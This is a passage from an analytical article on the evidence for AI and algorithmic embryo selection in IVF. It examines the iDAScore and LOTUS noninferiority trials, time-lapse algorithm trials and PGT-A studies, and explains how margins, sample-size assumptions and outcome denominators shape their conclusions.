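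If staff in a noninferiority trial often ignore the software they are supposed to follow, the two groups receive much the same treatment and get much the same results. This makes it easier for the trial to succeed, whereas in an ordinary trial it would hide a benefit. Researchers therefore usually run a second analysis that excludes patients whose treatment broke the protocol.

### The iDAScore trial

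ClinicalTrials.Veeva lists the iDAScore trial as VISA (*eValuating iDA Selection Ability*). Illingworth and colleagues report that embryologists at all 14 clinics followed the same written scheme to grade each patient's embryos and record a choice. A computer then randomly assigned the patient to a group. The 533 patients in the control group received the embryologist's choice. For the 533 in the AI group, the clinic ran iDAScore version 1.2 and transferred the highest-scoring embryo. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew the assignment until after the transfer. Vitrolife paid for the trial, and its employees helped design it and write it up, but independent organizations collected and analyzed the data.

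The primary outcome was a fetal heartbeat after the first transfer, with a noninferiority margin of 5 percentage points. In the AI group, 248 patients (46.5%) reached this outcome, compared with 257 (48.2%) in the control group. The difference was −1.7 points, with a standard error of 3.06 points and a 95% confidence interval of −7.7 to 4.3. The interval includes −5, so the trial did not demonstrate noninferiority. Excluding 64 patients for protocol violations barely changed the result (−1.4 points, −7.6 to 4.8).

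Live births were also less common in the AI group, with 212 (39.8%) compared with 232 (43.5%) in the control group. Illingworth and colleagues report the difference as −3.9 percentage points (−9.9 to 2.2). The gap was wider than for pregnancies because 36 pregnancies in the AI group didn't lead to a birth, compared with 25 in the control group. That could easily be due to chance, or to differences between the patients who became pregnant in each group.

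The software and the embryologist chose the same embryo for 344 of the 523 patients in the AI group (65.8%), and 48.3% of those 344 became pregnant. Of the other 179, who received the software's choice, 44.7% became pregnant. Nobody knows how often the embryologists' choices would have succeeded for those 179. The control group doesn't show this directly, because the clinics didn't run iDAScore for its patients.

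The results for fresh and frozen embryos are harder to explain.

| Type of first transfer | AI group | Control group | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 154 of 320 (48.1%) | 157 of 353 (44.5%) | 0.35 |
| Frozen, after freezing all embryos | 94 of 190 (49.5%) | 100 of 163 (61.3%) | 0.032 |

The gap between the two rows is larger than chance would usually produce (P = 0.022). Illingworth and colleagues suggest that iDAScore may give higher scores to embryos that survive freezing less well, or that the gap may arise partly because patients who froze all their embryos had more blastocysts (7.0 on average, compared with 4.2 for those with a fresh transfer). But the trial found no significant link between the number of blastocysts and the effect of the software, which counts against the second explanation. They also say the result may be due to chance. The control group's 61.3% is well above the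 other three figures in the table, and earlier retrospective studies had found that iDAScore did particularly well on thawed embryos.

The trial offers little support for the hope that AI helps older patients most. Chang expects the greatest benefit in patients aged 40 and over, because the AUC of Vitrolife's older KIDScore system rises from 0.596 in patients under 35 to 0.768 in those aged 43 and over. Among the trial's patients over 35, 37.3% became pregnant in the AI group and 39.0% in the control group. The interval for the difference is wide (−11.1 to 7.6 points), and the trial admitted nobody over 41, so a benefit at 43 remains possible.

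The trial also gives some reassurance that AI selection does not raise the share of boys. Retrospective studies had found more boys among high-scoring embryos, but in the trial boys made up 53.5% of births in the AI group and 58.6% in the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

iDAScore's clear advantage was speed. In a side study of 38 patients at three laboratories, choosing an embryo took 21 seconds on average with the software and 208 seconds by standard grading. That saves about three minutes per patient. Illingworth and colleagues point out that laboratory time is only one part of what IVF costs, and that the economics need their own study.

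### A sample size that assumed a gain

Illingworth and colleagues partly blame the inconclusive result on unexpectedly high pregnancy rates. They had expected 35.4% in the control group, and rates closer to 50% vary more by chance. They repeat this explanation in Medical Xpress' *Can AI pick IVF embryos as well as a human?* (2024). The explanation is correct, but it accounts for very little of the uncertainty in the result.

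Another assumption mattered far more. The trial's entry in the Australian New Zealand Clinical Trials Registry, ANZCTR's *Evaluation of the role of an artificial intelligence system (iDA)* (2020), shows that the planners expected iDAScore to raise the pregnancy rate by 5 points or more. For a 90% chance of demonstrating noninferiority, the previous section's formula for the number of patients per group becomes

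n = (1.96 + 1.28)² × [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₂(1 − s₂)] / (d + m)²,

where d is the true advantage of the new method and m is the margin. With success rates of 40.4% and 35.4%, d and m are both 0.05, and the formula gives the planners' figure of 494 to within rounding. If they had assumed that the two methods were equally good, d would have been 0 and they would have needed about 1,920 patients per group.

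So the trial was likely to succeed only if the software was better than the embryologists. At the clinics' actual pregnancy rates, the trial still had about a 90% chance of success if iDAScore brought the expected 5-point gain, but only about 37% if the two methods were equal. The trialists now estimate that a conclusive trial would need around 7,800 patients, but that figure assumes that iDAScore is 1.7 points worse than the embryologists, which is only 3.3 points from the margin.

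The trial's confidence interval ends at 4.3 points, so the improvement of 5 points or more that the planners hoped for is unlikely, at least for this version of the software and patients like these.

### LOTUS

Alife ran LOTUS at seven US clinics from 2022 to 2024. According to the FDA summary, embryologists in both groups graded the embryos in their clinic's usual way. In the Embryo Predict group, they then used the software's scores to choose, but could overrule them. LOTUS therefore compared embryologists' choices with and without the software, whereas in the iDAScore trial the software's scores determined the choice.

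Trials.co's *Evaluation of the Alife Hera System as an Adjunctive Tool* (2022) is a copy of the original registration, under the product's earlier name. It describes the trial as open label, meaning that nobody concealed the assignments. It lists a planned enrollment of 230, but a later version with the same title, on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, lists 440. Patients needed at least eight eggs to take part. Pregnancy rates were probably so high in both groups because of this requirement and because some patients had embryos with normal chromosome tests.

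In the main analysis, 97 of 133 patients (72.9%) in the Embryo Predict group became pregnant, compared with 102 of 150 (68.0%) in the control group. The difference is 4.9 percentage points, with an interval from −5.7 to 15.6. Embryo Predict passed because the lower end of the interval is within the 10-point margin Alife had set. But the interval includes zero, and according to the FDA summary the data do not support a claim of better pregnancy outcomes than standard care. Results by age look like noise, with the software group 8 points ahead among patients under 35, 9 points behind among those aged 35 to 37, and 12 points ahead among those over 37.

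#### Patients left out of the analysis

Alife enrolled 444 patients but excluded 161 (36%) from its main analysis, leaving 283. The analysis included only patients who had a transfer and at least two blastocysts to choose between. If a laboratory had tested the embryos' chromosomes, at least two embryos had to be normal. Requiring two embryos is sensible because no selection method can help a patient who has only one. Including such patients would have pulled the difference toward zero and made noninferiority easier to show.

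Alife applied the rule after randomization, which could bias the comparison. Random assignment makes two groups alike on average, even in ways nobody has measured, but only if the comparison includes everyone assigned. A rule that depended only on facts already settled at randomization would not cause bias. But whether a patient has a transfer can depend on later decisions, and in an open-label trial the assignment could influence those decisions. The analyzed groups were similar in age, weight and ethnicity, which is reassuring, but the FDA summary doesn't give the number of exclusions in each group or the pregnancy rates for all randomized patients.

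In a deliberately extreme example, counting the missing patients reverses the result. If each group had started with 222 patients and none of those left out had become pregnant, the rates would be 97 of 222 (43.7%) with the software and 102 of 222 (45.9%) without it. The software's lead of 4.9 points would become a deficit of 2.3. The true change is surely smaller, since some patients with a single embryo presumably had a transfer and became pregnant. The iDAScore trial avoids this problem because its main analysis includes all 1,066 patients.

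#### When embryologists overruled the software

Embryologists transferred an embryo other than the software's first choice in 25 of the 133 cases. In 12 of these, the chosen embryo scored within 0.1 of the top one on the software's scale from 0 to 1, and 9 of the 12 patients became pregnant. In the other 13, the gap was larger, and 10 patients became pregnant. In total, 19 of 25 patients (76%) became pregnant when embryologists overruled the software, compared with 78 of 108 (72%) when they followed it.

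There are too few cases to show that the embryologists were right to intervene, but there is no sign that intervening prevented any pregnancies. LOTUS provides limited evidence for a clinic that wants to automate the choice, because embryologists could catch a bad recommendation before it reached the patient, so a mediocre model might still have passed. The 25 cases may also understate how often embryologists disagreed with the software, since they may sometimes have accepted its choice when they would have picked a different embryo themselves.

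### Both trials under both margins

The two results are easiest to compare when the same margins are applied to both.

| | iDAScore trial | LOTUS |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the main analysis | 1,066 | 283 |
| Pregnancy rate with AI | 46.5% | 72.9% |
| Pregnancy rate with standard grading | 48.2% | 68.0% |
| Difference in points (95% interval) | −1.7 (−7.7 to 4.3) | 4.9 (−5.7 to 15.6) |
| Margin set in advance | 5 | 10 |
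| Noninferior with a 5-point margin? | No | No |
| Noninferior with a 10-point margin? | Yes | Yes |

Each trial's verdict would reverse under the other trial's margin. Researchers can't change a margin after seeing the data, so iDAScore missed its target and Embryo Predict met its own. But the verdicts differ mostly because the margins differ, so they are weak grounds for concluding that one product works and the other doesn't. Chang comes close to that conclusion in arguing that the two trials show a need to judge AI selection "by platform". The conclusion that both products failed is no better supported. King's Global Affairs (2026) is right that the tools have done no better than embryologists in randomized trials, but its headline, *AI Embryo Selection Keeps Failing Its Trials. British Clinics Sell It Anyway*, doesn't fit LOTUS.

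The two results differ by 6.6 points, with an interval of roughly −6 to 19, so chance alone could explain the gap. Their precision-weighted average is a difference of −0.1 points, with an interval from −5.3 to 5.1. The products, patients and ways of using the software differ too much for that average to describe any particular clinic, but it is a fair summary of the trial evidence. The trials show no visible effect, though a modest one in either direction remains possible.

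Both margins are also large compared with the gain of perhaps one to three percentage points that the retrospective comparisons imply for a patient with two embryos. A method could pass with a 10-point margin even if it led to one fewer pregnancy for every twenty patients.

### Why no benefit appeared

It would be tempting to blame the proxy. The models learned from heartbeats, patients want children, and the trials found no benefit. But both trials also counted heartbeats. The iDAScore trial looked for one at seven to nine weeks, and LOTUS at six to eight. No benefit appeared even on the measure the models were built to predict, so losses between pregnancy and birth can't be the reason. (They could still have made matters worse for iDAScore, given the 36 lost pregnancies against 25.)

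Illingworth and colleagues suggest that the control group may have done unusually well because its embryos were graded by a stricter, more consistent scheme than ordinary clinics use. But the AI group also beat expectations, with a rate of 46.5% against the roughly 40% expected when the trial was planned. Good grading can't explain that, because the software chose those embryos. Healthier patients or more careful treatment during the trial would have raised both groups' rates. The software might still have an advantage over careless grading, but a clinic could get that advantage by adopting the written scheme, without buying software.

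Frequent agreement explains more. When both methods pick the same embryo, the choice of method can't change the result, so

overall difference = share of patients with different choices × difference among those patients.

In the iDAScore trial, the software and the embryologists chose different embryos for 34.2% of patients. To raise the overall success rate by 5 percentage points, the software's choices would have had to succeed almost 15 points more often than the embryologists' in these patients. Likewise, a noninferiority margin of 5 points for all patients allows a loss of almost 15 points in this group. Dividing the trial's confidence interval by 0.342 gives a range from about 22 points worse to 13 points better for the group, so the trial provided very little information about the software's effect on them despite enrolling more than a thousand people. A trial that randomized only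 patients for whom the two choices differed could reach the same precision with far fewer participants.

Agreement between the software and the embryologists doesn't fully explain the result, since a third of patients did get a different embryo. In ROVER, Alife's study with simulated patients, all five embryologists picked the same embryo in about 65% of panels, while Embryo Predict disagreed with each of them in 36% to 41%, more often than they disagreed with one another. The software's different choices weren't clearly better, probably because the candidates were often about equally good. Half of the embryos that iDAScore selected in the trial scored 9.3 or more out of 9.9. It also chose top-graded blastocysts less often than the embryologists did (61.1% of transfers, compared with 68.5%), with no clear effect on pregnancies.

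Distorted labels could also be part of the explanation if training on discarded embryos taught the software to favor the same embryos as the embryologists, but the trials can't test this.

Neither trial was big enough to detect an improvement of two points, which would take well over ten thousand patients, so an improvement of that size may still exist. But low power can't explain why the trials found no large gain, and the 5-point gain that the iDAScore trial's planners assumed probably doesn't exist.

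When Vitrolife (2024) presented the results, it stressed that it had already improved on the tested version of the software. Version 2.0 has an AUC 0.04 higher on past transfers, though on different data. If all of that improvement carried over to choices within a cohort, it would add about 2 percentage points to the pregnancy rate for patients with two embryos. No published trial has tested whether it does. Vitrolife also claimed in the presentation that AI saves time "without compromising clinical outcomes", but the trial had failed to demonstrate within its margin that outcomes were not compromised. If the tested version is too old for the trial to count against the current product, the trial can't be used to support that product either.

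### Are trials too slow for software?

The trialists write in Medical Xpress that randomized trials take years and may not be the best way to study a technology that changes so fast, and Illingworth and colleagues call for alternative methods. The trial's own timeline supports their argument. They registered it in February 2020, finished recruiting in September 2022 and published in August 2024, more than a year after version 2.0 had been described in print. Another trial they cite, of an algorithm for day-3 embryos, was even more out of date when it was published. Between its registration in 2015 and its publication in 2023, most clinics switched to transferring blastocysts.

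However, the case for replacing trials with studies of existing records is weak here. The researchers write in Medical Xpress that their own retrospective studies suggested the system might do even better than a human expert, but the trial didn't confirm this. ASRM advises testing AI models in real use, preferably in a randomized trial.

Most of the delay also came from recruiting patients and publishing the results rather than from randomization itself, since a heartbeat is visible within weeks of a transfer. A clinic network that randomized routinely could test each new version of the AI as it was released. King's Global Affairs reports that British clinics now present AI as a step beyond evidence-based medicine and its slow, costly trials. According to the research it summarizes, the problem is that this moves the burden of proof from independent trials to the clinics' own figures.

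### A before-and-after study in the UK

The most favorable large result comes from a nonrandomized study. *Artificial Intelligence in Embryo Selection*, a cohort study that shares its title with the review by Maresca and colleagues, enrolled 1,187 patients at six UK clinics between January 2023 and March 2024. The clinics chose embryos by conventional grading for six months and with version 1.0 of iDAScore for another six. The pregnancy rate was 38.1% (223 of 585) with conventional grading and 45.7% (268 of 587) with the software. After adjustment for age, body mass index, a hormone that reflects egg supply, and the cause of infertility, the odds of pregnancy were 1.40 times as high with the software (1.11 to 1.77).

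The 7.6-point rise is unlikely to be due to chance, but the design can't separate the software's effect from that of anything else that changed between the two periods, such as a new culture medium, a change of staff, a different freezing policy, or more attention to embryo selection because a study was under way. Adjusting for patients' characteristics doesn't remove the effects of changes in the clinic. And because all of a clinic's patients moved to the new method together, the study is closer to six comparisons than to 1,172 independent results.

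The size of the effect is a reason to doubt it. If the software and the embryologists disagreed about as often as they did in the iDAScore trial by Illingworth and colleagues, the software's choices would have had to succeed about 22 percentage points more often when they differed. The effect could still be real if ordinary grading at the UK clinics was less consistent than the trial's strict scheme and so left more room for improvement. A randomized trial against ordinary practice could test this. For now, the iDAScore trial is better evidence on nearly the same software, and the upper end of its confidence interval is 4.3 percentage points.

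### iDAScore against KIDScore

One small randomized trial at two Swedish clinics compared iDAScore with KIDScore, which relies on manual entries (Bohlin, Kurkkio and colleagues, 2024, *Comparison of the deep learning tool iDAScore® and the current annotation model*). The trial randomized patients with at least two good blastocysts, assigning 64 to iDAScore and 62 to KIDScore. The pregnancy rate was 50.0% in both groups.

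The identical rates are weak evidence that the two methods perform equally well, because the groups were so small that the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 17 percentage points worse to 17 points better. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Comparing KIDScore D5 and iDAScore®* describes the study as a pilot to help plan a larger trial. The results do suggest that automating the scoring does not drastically lower the rate, and for a clinic that already uses KIDScore, the time saved may be reason enough to switch.

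### Trials under way

A university hospital in Brussels is running a larger trial of iDAScore, with 1,325 planned participants according to FindATrial's *Automated AI ranking of embryos with iDAScore*. All participants freeze all their embryos, so the trial will test the software in the setting where it did badly in Illingworth and colleagues' data. The clinic will thaw and transfer the embryos one at a time, in the order given by either iDAScore or an embryologist. The main measure is the average number of transfers needed for a clinical pregnancy.

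The Brussels trial measures the number of transfers per pregnancy. This suits a ranking better than the success of the first transfer, because it reflects the order of the whole cohort. By Dirican's argument, a better ranking can also change this number. But the trial still relies on the early endpoint, because it counts transfers per pregnancy instead of per birth. It began in December 2025, and the trial tracker Syfrah gives a timeline that runs until about late 2029.

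A trial registered in 2026 uses live birth after the first transfer as its primary endpoint. Epistemonikos' *Noninvasive Implantation Potential vs Morphology-Based Selection in IVF Single Blastocyst Transfer* (2026) describes the trial's selection method, NICS-AI. Embryos shed DNA into the fluid they grow in, and a laboratory can analyze that DNA for signs of abnormal chromosomes without taking cells from the embryo. NICS-AI software then combines the result with the embryo's grade and day of development. Li, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical outcomes of single blastocyst transfer*, tried an earlier form of this method at a hospital in Shijiazhuang, China.

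NICS-AI is more likely than image-based models to improve on embryologists' choices, because it uses information that isn't visible under a microscope. The choice of patients also improves its chances, because the trial will enroll 520 people who are aged 35 to 43 or have had at least two miscarriages, and chromosome errors are common in both groups. These errors also cause miscarriages, so a trial that measured outcomes only up to the fetal heartbeat could miss part of the benefit.

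The trial is still small for measuring birth rates. With 260 patients per group, it has an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 40% to about 52%, and could easily miss a smaller one. But the researchers will also count live births over up to three transfers within a year, and plan to follow the babies' health until a year after birth.

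## What time-lapse and chromosome-testing trials show about counting the right outcome

By Dirican's argument, a better ranking can't change cumulative live births among patients who use all their embryos, so a trial that counts only those births can miss a real improvement. Suppose a patient has two embryos, one with a 50% chance of leading to a live birth and one with a 30% chance. If the clinic transfers the second whenever the first fails, the chance of a birth is

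1 − (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.3) = 0.65,

and swapping the embryos only swaps the two factors. The order does change how many transfers the patient goes through. With the better embryo first, half of such patients need a second transfer, so the average is 1.5. With the weaker one first, 70% need a second, and the average is 1.7. A trial that counted births after the first transfer would find rates of 50% and 30%. If it counted cumulative live births, it would find 65% in both groups.

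### When a selection method changes cumulative births

The tie depends on patients coming back (and on freezing not harming the embryo that waits). If a share d of patients stop treatment after a failed first transfer, putting the better embryo first does raise the cumulative rate:

gain in cumulative live births = d × (p₁ − p₂),

where p₁ and p₂ are the chances of the better and the weaker embryo. If 30% stop, the rates are 60.5% and 54.5%, a gain of 6 points. So with two embryos per patient, the cumulative rate picks up only the part of the first-transfer gain that belongs to patients who give up. If a ranking raised success at the first transfer by 5 points and 30% of patients stopped after a failure, cumulative births would rise by 1.5 points. Trials create a similar effect when they stop counting after a year or after three transfers, because births from embryos still in the freezer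 don't count.

Discarding embryos changes which ones can be transferred, rather than the order of transfer. If the clinic discards the embryo with the 30% chance because it scored badly, the patient's chance of a birth falls from 65% to 50%. A perfect test would discard only embryos that could never lead to a birth, so the cumulative rate would stay the same. No method of selection can therefore raise the cumulative rate, except through its effect on patients who would otherwise give up or run out of time. A method that discards embryos can lower it.

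### Time-lapse trials

Clinics bought time-lapse incubators hoping for two benefits. Embryos can stay undisturbed while embryologists watch them on a screen, and software can use the timing of cell divisions to help choose among them. A trial that compares the whole system with ordinary incubation can't separate the effects of these two features.

*Time-lapse systems for embryo incubation and embryo assessment* (2019), the most recent Cochrane review of the subject, covers nine trials with 2,955 couples and rates their evidence as low or very low in quality. None of the trials had live-birth data on the effect of selection alone, which requires keeping both groups' embryos in time-lapse incubators. One trial with 163 participants made this comparison for ongoing pregnancies, but its odds ratio of 0.61 (0.32 to 1.20) was too imprecise to show whether selection raised or lowered the chance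 of pregnancy. None of the nine trials reported cumulative births.

Three later trials are much more informative. The largest is the Dutch SelecTIMO trial, which Kieslinger, Vergouw and colleagues (2023) describe in *Clinical outcomes of uninterrupted embryo culture with or without time-lapse-based embryo selection*. They randomized 1,731 couples from 15 clinics to three groups. In the first group, the embryos stayed undisturbed in the incubator and embryologists chose among them with the help of Eeva, an algorithm that predicts on day 3 which embryos will become blastocysts. In the second, the embryos also stayed undisturbed, but embryologists used ordinary grading. In the third, embryologists used ordinary grading and staff took the embryos out for inspection. All three groups used the same model of incubator, so comparing the first two isolates the effect of the algorithm.

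Within a year, 48.7% of couples in the Eeva group had conceived a pregnancy that led to a live birth, compared with 48.4% and 48.2% in the other two groups. The planners had hoped time-lapse selection would raise the cumulative ongoing pregnancy rate from 27% to 34.5%. By the formula above, if 30% of patients stopped after a failure, that 7.5-point gain would require raising the first transfer's success rate by 25 points, which even an excellent algorithm would be unlikely to do. Kieslinger and colleagues themselves now doubt that any selection method can improve cumulative rates, because freezing works so well that patients eventually receive most of their good embryos.

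The cumulative result alone is therefore weak evidence about how well Eeva chooses, but the trial also found no improvement in the outcomes that a better transfer order should improve. Couples in the Eeva group did not become pregnant sooner (hazard ratio 1.01 against undisturbed culture with ordinary grading, 0.86 to 1.19). They had 1.92 transfers on average, compared with 1.94 in the other groups, according to a later analysis of the trial's costs, *Cost-effectiveness of time-lapse monitoring with or without the use of embryo selection* (Kieslinger, Vergouw and colleagues, 2026). Unlike iDAScore, Eeva didn't save labor. Staff spent more time on each embryo up to day 3 in the Eeva group (about 250 seconds, compared with 153 in the control group), partly because they had to check and correct the software's record of cell divisions. The estimated extra cost was €237 per couple, although the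 interval (−€35 to €508) includes zero.

*Clinical effectiveness and safety of time-lapse imaging systems for embryo incubation* (Bhide, Chan and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with the same three-group design and 1,575 participants at seven centers in the UK and Hong Kong. Each center chose its own time-lapse system, and about 80% of transfers took place on day 5. The primary outcome was live birth after the first transfer. The rate was 33.7% with time-lapse selection, 36.6% with undisturbed culture alone and 33.0% with standard care. Neither time-lapse group differed significantly from standard care.

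The closest comparison to the AI trials is *A double-blind randomized controlled trial investigating a time-lapse algorithm* (Ahlström, Lundin and colleagues, 2022). At ten Nordic clinics, 776 patients with at least two good blastocysts received either the embryo with the best grade or the one that KIDScore rated highest. All the embryos grew in time-lapse incubators. KIDScore changed the embryologists' choice in 42% of cases, so the two methods had more opportunity to produce different results than in the iDAScore trial. The trial stopped early, after enrolling 47% of the planned patients, because the pandemic slowed recruitment.

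Together, the three trials give a fair picture of what time-lapse algorithms add when both groups' embryos grow in the same kind of incubator.

| Trial | Success after the first transfer | With algorithm | By eye | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, day 3 | Live birth | 28.4% | 28.2% | 0.3 (−5.6 to 6.2) |
| UK and Hong Kong, mostly day 5 | Live birth | 33.7% | 36.6% | −3.0 (−8.8 to 2.8) |
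| Nordic countries, day 5 | Heartbeat at 6 to 8 weeks | 47.4% | 48.1% | −0.7 (−8.2 to 6.7) |

Bhide and colleagues had planned to compare their two time-lapse groups only if one of them beat standard care, so the interval in that row comes from applying the usual formula to their counts. The precision-weighted average of the three differences is −1.2 points, with an interval from −4.8 to 2.4. This average is only a rough guide because the algorithms and endpoints differ, but it suggests that a gain of more than two or three points from this generation of software is unlikely.

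Women aged 39 and over seem to be an exception in the Dutch trial. Their cumulative rate of ongoing pregnancy was 40.0% with Eeva and 23.7% with ordinary grading in undisturbed culture. Reordering embryos could hardly produce a 16-point gain in a cumulative rate, especially among older women, who tend to have few embryos to reorder. The control group, which also had ordinary grading, reached 31.5%, so part of the gap comes from an unusually low rate in the undisturbed-culture group. Kieslinger and colleagues say that the finding could be due to chance. The trial by Bhide and colleagues supports that explanation, since 38 of 143 women aged 38 and over had a live birth with time-lapse selection and 44 of 155 had one with undisturbed culture alone.

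Bhide and colleagues argue that trials of a tool meant to find the best embryo in a cohort should count births after the first transfer, not cumulative live births. They are right that the cumulative rate is a poor way to detect a better ranking. It's still worth recording as a check for harm, because clinics also use scores to decide which embryos to freeze, and an embryo that isn't frozen can't be transferred later.

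### How discarding embryos raises the rate per transfer

PGT-A, the chromosome test, deliberately changes which embryos are transferred, because the clinic normally transfers only those that pass. Suppose 100 patients have two embryos each, and 80 of the 200 embryos are viable, meaning here that they would lead to a live birth if transferred. Based on the test, the clinic discards 90 of the 120 nonviable embryos and, by mistake, 8 of the 80 viable ones, leaving 102 embryos, of which 72 are viable. The live birth rate per transfer rises from 80/200 = 40% to 72/102 ≈ 71%, even though the patients have eight fewer viable embryos.

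To count births, we also assume that viability and test results are independent between a patient's two embryos, and that every patient continues until she gives birth or runs out of embryos.

| Per 100 patients | Without the test | With the test |
|---|---|---|
| Embryos available | 200 | 102 |
| Viable embryos available | 80 | 72 |
| Transfers | 160 | 84 |
| Failed transfers | 96 | 25 |
| Births | 64 | 59 |
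| Births per transfer | 40% | 71% |
| Births per patient | 64% | 59% |

A clinic that reported births per transfer would seem to have nearly doubled its success rate, even though five fewer patients had a baby. The test leaves 24 of the 100 patients with no embryo to transfer, so the per-transfer rate excludes them.

The same thing happens with real patients. A Japanese study by Sato and colleagues tested PGT-A in women whose earlier transfers had repeatedly failed. *Mapping the evidence and research gaps on preimplantation genetic testing for aneuploidy*, a 2026 scoping review, reports that study's live birth rates per transfer as 62.5% with PGT-A and 31.7% without, a statistically significant difference. *Conflicting Conclusions in PGT-A* (Pasotti, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results per cycle or egg retrieval, with 15 births out of 42 (35.7%) in the tested group and 13 out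 of 50 (26.0%) in the other. The birth counts and per-transfer rates imply about 24 transfers with testing and 41 without. Counting births per cycle or retrieval instead of per transfer reduces the advantage from 31 percentage points to 10, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

*Real-world evidence shows no consensus on PGT-A effectiveness depending on outcome denominator*, a 2026 review of seven large observational studies, found that every analysis per transfer favored PGT-A, while every analysis per started cycle or egg retrieval favored not testing. The worse results per cycle don't prove that testing does harm, because patients who chose it may have had worse prospects to begin with, a problem that randomized trials avoid.

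### PGT-A in randomized trials

*In Vitro Fertilization with Preimplantation Genetic Screening* (2007) reported the first large trial to weaken confidence in chromosome testing. Mastenbroek and colleagues randomized 408 women aged 35 to 41 in the Netherlands. The live birth rate was 24% with testing and 35% without, a statistically significant difference. Supporters of testing could reasonably blame the technique, because the laboratories had removed a single cell from each embryo on day 3 and checked only some of its chromosomes. The modern version takes several cells from a blastocyst and checks every chromosome.

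Munné, Kaplan and colleagues (2019) studied the modern version of chromosome testing in 661 women aged 25 to 40. Per transfer, 50% of the tested group and 46% of the control group had a pregnancy that continued to 20 weeks. Among all the women randomized, the rates were 41.8% with testing and 43.5% without. The tested group therefore did better per transfer but worse per woman randomized, though neither difference was significant. In women aged 35 to 40, the tested group had a significantly higher rate per transfer (51% to 37%), but the difference was not significant among all the women randomized in that age group.

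The largest trial, by Yan, Qin and colleagues (2021), randomized 1,212 women in China aged 20 to 37 who had at least three good blastocysts. The cumulative live birth rate within a year was 77.2% with PGT-A and 81.8% with ordinary selection, a difference of −4.6 points (−9.2 to 0.0). These women had little to gain from the test because they were young and had plenty of embryos. But based on the example with 200 embryos, we would expect a loss of about five points if the test sometimes discards a viable embryo.

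In contrast, *Preimplantation Genetic Testing for Aneuploidy Versus Morphological Selection in Women Aged 35–42*, a recent pilot trial with 50 women in each group, reports cumulative live birth rates of 72% with PGT-A and 52% without it after up to three transfers. The difference was significant before adjustment (P = 0.04) but not after (P = 0.08). A test can't create viable embryos, so a true gain of 20 points would have to come from patients who would otherwise have given up or used all three transfers on embryos that could not lead to a live birth. Some gain is plausible at these ages because chromosome errors are common. Most of the difference is probably due to chance, but the result justifies a larger trial in older women, whom the Chinese trial left out.

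Pasotti and colleagues pooled eleven studies, some randomized and some not. In the four that reported births per started cycle or egg retrieval, the live birth rate was 54.7% with PGT-A and 54.0% without (relative risk 1.04, 0.91 to 1.18). In the seven that reported births only per transfer, the rate was 52.7% with PGT-A and 37.9% without (relative risk 1.21, 1.05 to 1.40). The two results come from different studies with different patients, so the denominator may not be the only reason they differ.

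Two of the four entries in the per-cycle group also look wrong. For the trial by Munné and colleagues, the table includes only 356 of the 661 women, apparently those under 35. For the Chinese trial, it lists 382 births among 576 tested women and 369 among 594 untested women. These appear to be first-transfer results, because the cumulative totals were 468 and 496 births among 606 women in each group. PGT-A was about 4 percentage points ahead in that trial after the first transfer but almost 5 points behind in cumulative births. Using the results for all randomized women in both trials lowers the pooled relative risk from 1.04 to about 0.99. The corrected figures still support the conclusion that testing doesn't raise the number of patients who have a child.

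It is still unclear whether PGT-A helps women with repeated miscarriages. Two cohort studies from 2026, neither of them randomized, had conflicting results. *Cumulative live birth following preimplantation genetic testing for aneuploidy versus conventional IVF/ICSI*, a single-center study, found no improvement in cumulative live births per retrieval. *Preimplantation Genetic Testing for Aneuploidy Improves Cumulative Live Birth Rate*, from Nanjing, found more births and fewer miscarriages.

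### The case against embryo selection

Gleicher, Gayete-Lafuente and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why the hypothesis of embryo selection in IVF/ICSI must finally be reconsidered* that decades of research on choosing embryos have pursued a "failed hypothesis". They accept that basic grading separates better embryos from worse ones. But they say the eggs collected in one retrieval have a fixed chance of leading to a birth, which the laboratory can reduce but not increase. In their view, selection beyond basic grading can at most bring a pregnancy a few months sooner, and only for patients with many embryos. They want researchers to concentrate on the period before retrieval, when treatment might still change the quality of the eggs.

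They also argue that the embryos within a cohort are too similar for selection to make much difference. The null results of the time-lapse trials are consistent with this explanation, but also with the algorithms being no better than an embryologist at detecting differences that do exist.

Their strongest criticism is that selection destroys viable embryos. PGT-A samples the outer layer of the blastocyst, whose chromosomes may differ from those of the cells that form the fetus. Embryos can also shed abnormal cells after the biopsy. Gleicher and colleagues point to healthy births from embryos that had failed the test, and believe that clinics have probably discarded hundreds of thousands of embryos with decent chances. They don't show how they reached that number. The risk of discarding a viable embryo also depends heavily on the type of result. Cimadomo and colleagues cite evidence that embryos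 with a whole-chromosome error almost never lead to a birth, so discarding them prevents few births. It is much harder to defend discarding mosaic embryos, whose biopsies contain both normal and abnormal cells.

Growing embryos to day 5 is also a kind of selection, since some stop developing before then. Gleicher and colleagues suspect that a few of these would have survived in the uterus if transferred earlier. ESHRE (2023) reported that a Dutch trial randomized 1,202 women to transfer on day 3 or day 5 and found no difference in cumulative live births. This suggests that the longer culture loses few births, if any, but doesn't add any either.

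The central argument holds for patients who use all their embryos. But many patients stop early, so Gleicher and colleagues overstate it when they write that the choice of the first embryo doesn't affect the cumulative chance at all. A delay of a few months can also matter. If none of a 40-year-old's embryos will lead to a birth, she is better off learning this quickly, while a second retrieval still has a reasonable chance of success.

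### What fewer failed transfers are worth

Defenders of selection can still make a good case for it even if cumulative births don't rise. Each failed transfer puts the patient through weeks of preparation and waiting, and a miscarriage is worse. In the example with 200 embryos, the test prevented 71 failed transfers but led to 5 fewer births. Some patients would accept that exchange, while others would find it appalling.

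Fewer failures may even lead to more births if failure makes people give up. In the same example, many more patients have a failed transfer without the test. If more than about 27% of patients stop after a failed transfer, the tested group has more births, even though testing led to 8 viable embryos being discarded. That figure depends on invented numbers, but the example shows why a trial in which nearly everyone continues treatment might underestimate the value of testing in clinics where many patients leave.

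Evidence on whether PGT-A reduces miscarriage is mixed. In the Chinese trial, 8.7% of women in the PGT-A group and 12.6% in the control group lost a clinical pregnancy, so the test probably spared some women a miscarriage even though fewer of them had a child. In the pilot with older women, 6 of 48 who followed the protocol with testing miscarried, compared with 4 of 46 without it, but these numbers are too small to show much. According to Pasotti and colleagues, the American professional societies still consider the benefit uncertain. The time-lapse trials found no reduction in failed transfers or miscarriages, so on present evidence the algorithms can't be defended on these grounds.

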